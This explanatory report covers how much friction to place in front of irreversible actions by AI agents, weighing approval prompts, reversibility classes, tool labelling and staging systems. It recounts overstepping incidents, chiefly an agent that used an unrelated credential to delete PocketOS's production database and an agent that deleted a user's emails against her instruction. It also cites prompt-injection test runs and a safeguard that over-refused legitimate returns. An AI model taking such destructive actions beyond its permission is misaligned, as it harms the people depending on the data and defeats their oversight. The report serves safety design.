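# How much friction to place in front of irreversible actions by AI agents

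## What is deliberate friction, and why do irreversible actions call for it?

Deliberate friction is any delay, confirmation, second approval or block that someone places on purpose between an AI agent's decision and its effect. Banks do something similar when they ask customers for a code before a large transfer. AI agents delete files, send messages, move money and change live systems, often faster than anybody can follow, so the people who build and use them have to decide how many of these obstacles to add, and where.

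The case for friction is strongest where an action is irreversible, meaning that the people responsible for it cannot restore what it changed or make up for the damage without unreasonable expense or effort. If an agent renames the wrong folder, its user can notice later and rename it back. If the agent permanently deletes the only copy of the folder, the user cannot recover it, so any check has to come before the deletion.

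Chatbot designers have a related idea. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes designed or productive friction as constraints that add effort or interruption so that people reflect on an AI's answer before relying on it. Friction for agents differs in that it slows the machine rather than the person, and it usually brings in a person.

### From a request to an effect

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For example, a worker at an online shop might ask an agent to refund an order that got lost in the post and let the customer know.

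OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides what happens next into five steps. The shop's application sends the request to the model with a list of tools, here one that issues refunds and one that sends email. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives details such as the order number and the amount. No money moves until the application runs the code behind the tool, which issues the refund. The application then passes the result back to the model, which either writes a closing reply or makes another tool call, this time for the email.

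So the model never acts on the shop's bank account directly. It produces a request, which ordinary software carries out. Friction goes between the request and its execution.

An approval prompt fills that gap by asking a person whether to proceed. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a typical prompt, with a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a line stating that the command requires approval. The user can refuse, approve the command, approve it and skip further questions about commands of that kind, or approve it and switch to a mode in which a second model does the reviewing. Two of the three ways to approve also reduce later prompts.

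The shop's email call deserves more care than its refund call. If the refund goes to the wrong customer, the shop might get the money back, but it can't unsend an email. The most it can do about a wrong email is compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state, such as a second email apologising for the first.

### The forms of friction and what they cost

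The form that takes the least effort is a notice after the fact, such as a message telling the worker that the refund went out. It doesn't prevent the action, but it lets somebody start on repairs sooner. A one-click confirmation takes a glance and a second or two. A typed confirmation, where the user has to enter the name of what is about to be deleted, takes a little longer and is harder to do without looking.

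The next form of friction is a timed delay, or cooling-off period, during which anyone with the authority can cancel. It can take hours but requires hardly any attention. A second approver, someone other than the person who gave the agent its task, requires another person's attention and a wait until they are available. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide agent controls, describes the principle as separating the ability to start an operation from the authority to approve it. In its design, approval lets the action run, refusal ends it, and a request that nobody answers either ends or stays on hold, as the organisation chooses. The last form is an outright block, which loses the whole value of the action whenever the action was legitimate.

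The order is only rough. A two-day delay before closing an unused account inconveniences no one, while the same delay before repairing a crashed website could do far more harm than requiring approval from a second person who answers the phone. Blocking an action that no one ever needs to take also inconveniences no one.

Two numbers describe how well a safeguard works. Its catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that it stops, and its false block rate is the share of harmless ones that it stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week, 10 of them harmful, and an automatic filter blocks 8 of the 10, for a catch rate of 80 percent. The filter also blocks 99 of the 990 harmless actions, for a false block rate of 10 percent. Somebody then has to sort out 107 blocks, 99 of which were mistakes. If only one of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the same two rates would give about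 100 mistaken blocks and at most one correct one.

False blocks are hard to avoid because the same command can be harmless or ruinous. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) recounts an anonymised case in which two coding agents each deleted a table from a company's live database. Both tables were scratch tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild. A filter on that command would have produced two false blocks, though on another day it might have prevented a ruinous deletion.

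Approval prompts complicate the count because a prompt pauses every action that reaches it but stops only those the person refuses. Its catch rate therefore depends on the person as much as on the software, and much of the burden it adds is lost time.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened next.

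The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an API token (a password that programs use) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and had not known that it could also delete production data. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database that paying customers depended on and the backups stored in the same volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

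On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account, written by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's that the agent used a Railway token on the user's machine to make one authenticated call. They disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular uses. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says instead that the agent used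 an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud, in an article that draws on an interview with the head of a security vendor. The founder's and hosting company's version is the one to believe, because they had reason to contradict each other and both name a Railway token.

Crane got the data back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the backups had only looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team restored them within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. Whether the deletion was irreversible depended on copies that Crane did not know he could access, which is one reason sorting actions by reversibility is harder than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome,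 in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and the show could not air.

Railway already had a form of friction that would have helped PocketOS. When a person deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours and offered an undo button, but it carried out deletions requested through the API immediately. Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the loss, so a 48-hour delay would have left him ample time to cancel. The delay would also have caused little inconvenience, since hardly anyone needs a disk volume deleted within the hour. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

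Confirmation is a less certain remedy. Crane asks for a kind that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a typed volume name or an approval by text message. Approval by text message meets that condition, but a typed name may not, because an agent that can compose a deletion request can probably add the volume's name to it, unless the name has to be typed somewhere only a person can reach. A second approver would very likely have refused, but would have taken a colleague's time on every deletion. A block would have been less of a burden, because Railway would have rejected the request if the token had been valid only for domains, and the agent's task did not require a deletion. None of these measures was in place. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which scores such losses for insurers, gives the technical controls in this case a zero.

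### Telling an agent to wait

PocketOS had written safety rules. According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own configuration warned the agent against destructive commands. An incident two months earlier shows how little protection such rules can provide.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at one time, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation to make room. Yue wrote that her instruction was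 lost in the compression. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to kill the processes. She called it a "rookie mistake" but was not sure she had the full explanation. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one.

An instruction to pause makes a pause more likely, but the model can lose, misread or disregard it. The system can instead enforce the pause in the software between the tool call and its execution, where the model's mistakes can't remove it. If Yue's email tool had required a click for each deletion, her emails would have stayed in her inbox while the prompts went unanswered, even after the model lost her instruction. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while written instructions only shape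 what the model tries to do.

Enforcement also has gaps. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that if an agent deletes mail through a dedicated tool, a system that records consent can flag each unapproved deletion. If the agent deletes mail with a general-purpose shell command instead, the system can flag the unapproved command but not the emails it deleted.

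The same work also lists a subagent that got a file path wrong and deleted a user's home directory. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. But we can't tell from incident reports how often such failures happen, because the reports leave out the actions that went fine.

### How rare irreversible actions are

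In a February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build on Claude. About 0.8 percent, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. Of all the sampled calls, about 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

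These figures are a model's judgements about one provider's traffic, and Anthropic could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons. When its researchers checked the labels where they could, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was, so the 73 percent is an upper bound. That figure also covers all tool calls, not just the irreversible ones. Some of the riskier calls may have been tests with no real effect. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that mainly handles payments or customer messages could easily have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

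Irreversible actions may also be fairly common per task even though they are rare per call. A coding task can involve many small file edits, each counted as one call. At 0.8 percent, a task of 125 calls contains one irreversible action on average, though such actions surely cluster in certain kinds of work.

Still, if the 0.8 percent figure is accurate, a user who must approve every action answers 125 prompts for each irreversible one. Most of the irreversible actions are also fine, since they are emails that somebody wanted to send. People tire of the prompts and start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment with conversational AI in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and found too much a burden. Anthropic warns for similar reasons against rules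 that would make people approve every action, though it also sells the agents that such rules would slow down.

A system that doesn't require human approval saves time, but it occasionally lets through a call that deletes a company's database. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats this tradeoff as the basic dilemma of the approval gate. It proposes sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. The system would then refuse some actions automatically, approve others automatically, and send only the rest to a person.

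## How can one tell whether an agent's action can be undone?

Under the strict definition used in automated planning, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state that existed before it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in *POLAR* to build a safeguard that checks an agent's tool calls. The definition works well for an agent that creates an empty folder on its user's own disk, because deleting the folder puts everything back as it was.

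An agent's action is hard to undo once other people can see or use what the agent changed. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a company that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did. Similarly, an email cannot be undone once the recipient has read it.

Some payments can't be refunded. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and the total is over budget, so the agent tries to cancel. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Issuing a refund can also be a mistake. If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether any money moved, so a refund could pay out money that never came in.

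An agent can meet the strict definition and still do damage when it works on shared files. Suppose it edits a report, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the agent restores the version from before its own edit. This returns the file to its earlier state but deletes the colleague's paragraph.

### Severity and permission

An irreversible action need not be serious. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm that hijacked agents do, lists reversibility and severity separately for ten office tools. Deleting a file is irreversible and has severity level 3, while creating a calendar event is reversible but can reach level 4, depending on the participants. An agent might permanently delete a temporary file that nobody needs, or take a hospital's booking system offline for an afternoon, which is serious even though it can be reversed.

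Whether an agent has permission to act is also separate from whether the action can be undone. The token that the PocketOS agent found allowed it to delete a storage volume, whether or not anyone could recover the data. A customer who asks a shop to cancel an order has authorised the cancellation, even if it is hard to reverse.

An action's reversibility determines when it has to be checked, and its severity determines how much effort the check deserves. The check may be unnecessary if the user has already asked for exactly that action.

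### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests how freely an agent may act in each.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
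| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; covers changes to access, passwords and availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosed information or the destruction of an only copy | Never act alone |

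The boundary between R1 and R2 matters most for friction, because from R2 upward the agent has to ask or draw on a budget. A call that changes something must meet three requirements to count as R1. There must be a full record of the earlier state, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every database change could meet the first requirement even if the agent has no way to restore the old values.

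If a call has several effects, the one hardest to recover from determines its class. A call that the classifier does not recognise gets R4, so a missing label leads to an unnecessary prompt rather than an unchecked deletion. An organisation can lower a call's class to suit its own systems if it documents the reason, unless the call discloses information.

An action's class also depends on whose ability to undo it counts. The PocketOS deletion was R3 because Railway's staff could restore the data, but Crane did not know that and would have labelled it R4. Anyone at PocketOS who had labelled the deletion in advance should also have chosen R4.

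### Five actions, classified

Reading a file is R0, since nothing outside the agent changes. But once an agent has read private data, any later call that sends data out could leak it. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore tracks the session and raises such calls to R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. Some tools also do more than their names suggest. One browser search tool in their collection can save its results to a file, and a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can trigger functions that change data.

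Editing a file with a saved copy is R1 if the software confirms the copy before the edit, the agent can write the old version back, and nobody outside has seen the new one. If the copying fails, the edit has the same class as it would without a copy. The copy protects only the file, so if saving the file automatically updates a public website, the edit is R4, because restoring the file does not undo what visitors have already read.

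Classifying a refund takes more judgement. To undo one, the shop has to get the money back from the customer. If the customer has agreed that the shop may charge the same card again, and the fee is known, the refund is R2. More often the shop would have to write and ask for the money, which makes the refund R3 because recovery depends on somebody else's cooperation. R3 is therefore a sensible default. For small sums, the shop could set in advance an amount it is willing to lose, like the pre-approved budget that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for R2.

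Programmers often keep a shared project in Git, software that records each change as a commit. A force-push replaces the shared history with the sender's version, dropping any commits that version lacks. This is R1 on a branch that only the agent uses, if the old position was recorded first. On a shared branch it is normally R3. A colleague's computer may still hold the lost commits, but somebody has to notice the loss, find the commits, and untangle whatever people have since built on the new history. It becomes R4 if no copy survives, or if the push exposes a password to outsiders.

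Waghmare and Sufi classify every intended delivery to outsiders, such as an email to a customer, as R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. A message still waiting in an outbox that the agent controls is R1, because nobody has received it. But when a change merely triggers a notification, they classify only the change. Moving a meeting, which may automatically email every guest, can therefore get a lower class than writing to the same guests with the same news. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

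A tool's name is rarely enough to determine an action's class, which also depends on the arguments the agent fills in, such as the recipient or the file path. Waghmare and Sufi first assign each tool the class of its broadest effect, then lower it for narrow, recognisable uses, such as a preview that writes nothing. They tested 58 of these lowering rules. The setting also matters. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

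### Where other schemes disagree

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It classes a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, the email is R4, while a payment that the payer can get back at a known cost would be only R2. The two schemes therefore give nearly opposite answers for two of the most common consequential actions an agent takes.

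The schemes disagree because they serve different purposes. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working, so they ask whether a later step can make the result acceptable under the new instructions. A correction can do that for an email with the wrong meeting time, but not for one that sent the payroll to the wrong person. Since friction exists to catch mistakes, including wrong recipients, the stricter class is better for deciding where to pause.

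The word "idempotent" can also mislead. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Programmers normally use it for actions that have no further effect when repeated, which, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, include deletion. A programmer who sorted tools by the usual meaning would put deletion in the safest class.

Kang and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1 instead of classes. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down the known ways to undo it and a weight, *w*, for how confident they are. The score of an undo step then depends on its kind:

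- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- An undo that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- A partial compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or sends something outside, scores 0.

POLAR gives a sequence the score of its weakest step and rejects anything below 0.80. Suppose a person has 0.9 confidence in the entry for changing a flight. If the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 and the change passes, but if the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.72 and POLAR rejects it.

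In tests, the method did as much harm as good. Kang and colleagues tried it with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. In the shop, POLAR most often refused returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the lower scores.

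Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. For one model, Kang and colleagues ran a version with so few undo routes that it refused almost every change. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of runs. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from acting. The scores also measure completed tasks, and nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless.

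### How far to trust the labels

Somebody has to label the tools for any of these schemes to work. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in the three classes between.

R4 therefore contains 21 percent of the tools, whereas Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of calls in its study as irreversible. The definitions differ, but much of the gap probably arises because agents read far more often than they send or delete. The number of dangerous tools is a poor guide to how often an agent will use one. Zhai and colleagues overlook this when they use the share of a task's tools that are not freely reversible to estimate how many such actions the task involves. Their estimate would be right only if agents used every tool equally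 often.

To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

The review was not independent, because Sufi co-authored the scheme and was the only person who rated the tools. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved, in batches, classes that an AI had proposed. Waghmare and Sufi had also drafted the registry with AI help, so the comparison is partly between two sets of AI suggestions. They say that the match rate does not measure accuracy.

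The ratings matched for 58 of 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, but for 17 of 80 in the middle three classes. Of the 31 tools in R1, the review left one there and moved the other 30 up, so under the suggested rules an agent would have to ask or spend from a budget before using nearly all of them. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates how much of the registry is in dispute. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match from 51 percent to about 74 percent.

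Labels can be obtained with less effort from the tools themselves. MCP lets toolmakers attach hints, for example that a tool only reads or may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools and found that 118 of the results differed from the registry. In 85 of those cases, the hint gave the higher class. The translation can't produce R2, because no hint covers compensation. The 20 tools that would need approval under the registry but not under the hints are more worrying. Fourteen of them are in R4, and ten of those had hints marking them as read-only.

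*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools, and each server in the sample had labelled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that hints were widely used there but were too coarse to establish, for instance, whether an action has a working undo. Under the MCP specification, applications must not trust hints from servers they do not already trust.

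Labelling goes better when the question is easier, such as what type of action a tool performs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people label 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, by actions such as deleting, sending or spending. Their agreement was .88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yan then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same task, using 20 of the tools to refine its instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model matched the people's main label on 90 percent of the test tools and their complete set of labels on 69 percent.

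These figures are not evidence that Yan's labels are better than Waghmare and Sufi's, since Yan did not ask whether anyone could undo the action. People can usually tell from a tool's description that it deletes files, but the description rarely mentions the backups, permissions and other people's work that determine whether the files can be recovered. An organisation could reasonably let a model label what its tools do, and have the people who run its systems decide what is recoverable.

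### What the classes change in practice

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their classes would put prompts in better places. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and worked out where different rules would have paused it. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read, and the other 1,209 were harmless.

The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could tie 29 of these successes to a particular action. A simple rule requiring confirmation for writes but not for reads would have paused 18 of the 29 actions. Their session-aware guard would have paused all 29. A web address can carry information out, so the guard treats fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. This accounts for the additional 11 actions, and when they switched that assumption off, the count went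 back to 18. The improvement therefore came from the rule about leaks through apparent reads, and the finer grading of reversibility added nothing on this measure.

The guard also did not reduce the number of prompts. Over the harmless runs it would have produced 1,904, or about one for every five calls, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. Prompting only for high-severity actions would have reduced the number to 1,087, but would have paused only 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

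The guard requires approval for every action rated R2 or higher. Most of the harmless runs were customer-service tasks, which routinely involve changing bookings or orders, and very few of those changes qualify as R1. Adding saved copies of private files removed only one prompt from the harmless runs. The classes might work better for an agent that mostly edits local files, but Waghmare and Sufi did not test one. They replayed old recordings, so nobody approved or refused anything, and the results can't show how an agent or a person would react to a pause.

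### Asking a model at run time

A system can use a model to assess each action as it comes up instead of labelling every use of a tool in advance. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines the two approaches. The developer marks each kind of action as "always", "maybe" or "never" irreversible. Uploading a file is marked "always", so the user has to approve it, while scrolling is marked "never" and goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button is marked "maybe" because it could open a menu or place an order, so a second model checks the particular click to determine whether the user needs to approve it.

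This way, the model judges only cases where a fixed label would often be wrong. It can't let an upload skip the prompt or require one for a scroll, however badly it misreads the page. The developer can still choose the wrong fixed labels, and an upload to the user's own private folder triggers a prompt it hardly needs.

It is less clear how well models judge the uncertain cases. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) tested language models on the consequences of actions in phone apps and found them unreliable on the subtler categories. Today's models are far stronger, so that result is a poor guide to them. More recently, Kang and colleagues compared POLAR's written rules with a critic model that judged each proposed change in light of the conversation. The rules scored higher with all six models on the airline tasks, but the critic scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task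 set for the shop and the phone company, sometimes by very little. The critic can see what the customer asked for, which is an obvious advantage for requests such as returning a pair of shoes.

Run-time judgement can also be inconsistent. Yan had the model label 10 difficult tools ten times each, and the action labels for 5 of them changed between runs. The labels for 10 clear-cut tools stayed the same every time. A stored label may be wrong, but it doesn't vary between runs, and somebody can correct it.

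### Which mistake costs more

A labeller that mistakes an irreversible action for a safe one lets it run without any check, while the opposite mistake makes somebody spend a few seconds on a prompt. Asking whenever there was any doubt would make sense if these were the only consequences.

Models do not reliably err on the side of caution. Yan simulated a user who had banned each type of action, and found that the model's labels failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Referring low-confidence labels to a person reduced the misses only to 11 percent and raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent, because the model had been confident in most of its mistakes. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to be too cautious when they read tools' source code to decide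 which were destructive. Two people checked a sample and disagreed with the models on 5 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five cases, the models had labelled a tool as destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless.

Yao and colleagues also show that caution leads to many unnecessary prompts when labels are missing. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications that run agents, and found that the default settings did not require a person's approval in 60.7 percent of the pairs. If every application prompted unless a tool's hints marked it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4 percent, all from destructive tools whose hints wrongly mark them as safe. But the share of pairs with a prompt on a harmless tool would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. A filter had already flagged these harmless tools as suspicious, so the figures do not apply to harmless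 tools in general.

At that rate, the few seconds add up and approval fatigue becomes likely, so treating unknown calls as R4 is a good rule only while they are rare. An organisation can keep them rare by first labelling the tools its agents use most, and by having a person check any tool that is marked safe but can write, send or delete.

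## Can actions be made undoable instead of being held for approval?

Actions can often be made undoable if they change only files or records the organisation controls. Software can save what it needs to reverse a change and let the agent carry on, and a person can review the result later. The user answers fewer prompts, but somebody has to pay for storage, build the recovery system and check what the agent did.

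### Saved copies, soft deletion and recall windows

The simplest method is to save a copy before each change. This takes up storage and a little time, and it protects only what the copy includes. Many programmers rely on Git for this, but Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that Git tracks only selected files inside one project. It often leaves out large files and files that contain passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. Some storage systems can roll back an entire disk instead, but this may discard unrelated work the user has done in the meantime.

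Soft deletion hides an item but keeps its data for a set period, as a computer's recycle bin does. Railway's 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its dashboard had the same effect. The person deleting something loses no time, but the storage stays occupied, and data that should be gone, such as the records of a customer who asked for their removal, remains until the period ends. An agent trying to free up disk space will find that it has freed none, and may then delete the hidden data permanently.

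For messages, the nearest equivalent is a recall window. Email programs with an "undo send" button typically hold each message for a few seconds before sending it, and the button cancels it during that time. This helps a person who spots a typing error just after clicking, but it does little when an agent sends messages while its user is doing something else.

### Undoing a task step by step

A task that spans several companies' systems has no single state that anyone could copy and restore. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way around this in 1987, the saga pattern, which pairs each step of a task with a compensating step that reverses or makes up for it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the pattern to groups of AI agents. If the third step of a task fails, the system runs the compensating step for the second and then the one for the first.

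For example, an agent that books a train and then a hotel, but can't get a flight, cancels the hotel first and then the train. It works backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones. An agent that opens a customer account and places an order on it may have to cancel the order before it can close the account.

For each step, SagaLLM records the inputs and outputs, the action that would compensate for the step, and the other steps that depend on it. It keeps this record because a model can lose track of early steps during a long task.

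Sagas lack some of the protections of ordinary database transactions, so other people can see a half-finished result and act on it, for instance by arranging a meeting around a hotel booking that the agent is about to cancel. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) requires that a failed run leave no unintended side effects. Sagas can't always meet this requirement, because some compensating steps incur costs, such as a cancellation fee, and others fail.

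Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner or model cannot remove such costs once the agent has acted. They suggest redesigning the tools or leaving irreversible steps until last. In the earlier example of the 1,500-euro trip, an agent that booked the refundable hotel first and checked the total before buying the flight would only have had to cancel the hotel.

A saga also starts undoing steps only when one fails, but many harmful actions succeed. The PocketOS deletion, for example, worked exactly as requested. Kang and colleagues describe a broader trigger in STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. It carries out repairs in limited batches, scores how severe the fault is, and uses the score to decide whether to keep a batch. An "undo agent" keeps a list of executed actions so that it can reverse them. Scoring can catch a repair that ran without errors but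 made the service worse, as long as the score reflects the damage.

Tests of compensation have had mixed results. Kang and colleagues tried their own simplified version of SagaLLM's approach on the customer-service tasks described earlier, and the average task-completion score rose in only 7 of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested recovery more directly in *Task-State Governance* with TaskVM, a system that operates ordinary applications by clicking and typing. It undoes a step either by reversing the clicks or by compensating, for example with a cancellation message. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two comparison agents with no restore function restored it in none of their 8. Across the whole benchmark, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler comparison agent, though much of that time was spent checking results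 rather than undoing them.

### Staging changes until a person accepts them

Staging keeps an agent's changes out of the real files until a person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that does this, called YoloFS after "YOLO mode", programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approval prompts. YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk, so it catches a deletion whether the agent uses the usual delete command or a script.

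When the agent edits a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only records that the file should appear deleted. The agent sees its changes as if they were real and can keep building on them. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes to the disk, discard them, or leave them for later, but the agent can't commit its own work.

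YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. An agent that notices damage can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. The abandoned changes stay in the log, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Staging can't help with reading, because once a program has read a password, that can't be undone. YoloFS therefore lets the user set rules for files and folders. When a command tries to open one the user hasn't decided about, YoloFS pauses the command and asks. If nobody answers in time, it refuses access.

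In the main test, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For instance, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model let the damage happen in 10 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for it.

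In the remaining 3 tasks, Claude accepted the damage as part of the job. One script copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original, which Claude took for normal deployment. Another replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and Claude judged the new settings safe.

Zhong and colleagues count all 11 tasks as protected, because the changes in those 3 were still staged and the user could reject them. This assumes the user would catch what the agent missed. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a separate speed test on the Linux kernel source code, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to review one by one.

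Staging reduced interruptions on routine work. Zhong and colleagues gave the agents 112 tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded on 99 percent of them with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, while its average number of requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS. It runs commands in a sandbox, an area with restricted access, and asks only when a command has to run outside it. These counts exclude the review at the end of a session. A program answered all the prompts, so the test didn't measure how well a person would have decided.

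Reading and writing files with YoloFS took about as long as on an ordinary disk, and committing the 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. A more serious drawback is that nobody else can use the agent's work until the user commits it. YoloFS also stages only local files, so it could not have held back the PocketOS deletion, which was a request to another company's server.

### When someone else has worked on the file since

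Recovery becomes harder when people keep working after the agent's mistake. Suppose software saves a copy of a shared document at 9:00, and an agent then enters a wrong price. At 9:30 a colleague adds a delivery date in another paragraph. At 10:00 somebody notices the error. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to recover in situations like this.

Restoring the 9:00 copy removes the wrong price, but it also removes the delivery date, which is lost like the colleague's paragraph in the earlier report example. A check that only compared the document with the saved copy would still show a perfect recovery.

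A more cautious method restores the copy only if the document has not changed since the agent's edit. Here it has changed, so the software leaves the document as it is, including the wrong price, and a person has to correct the price.

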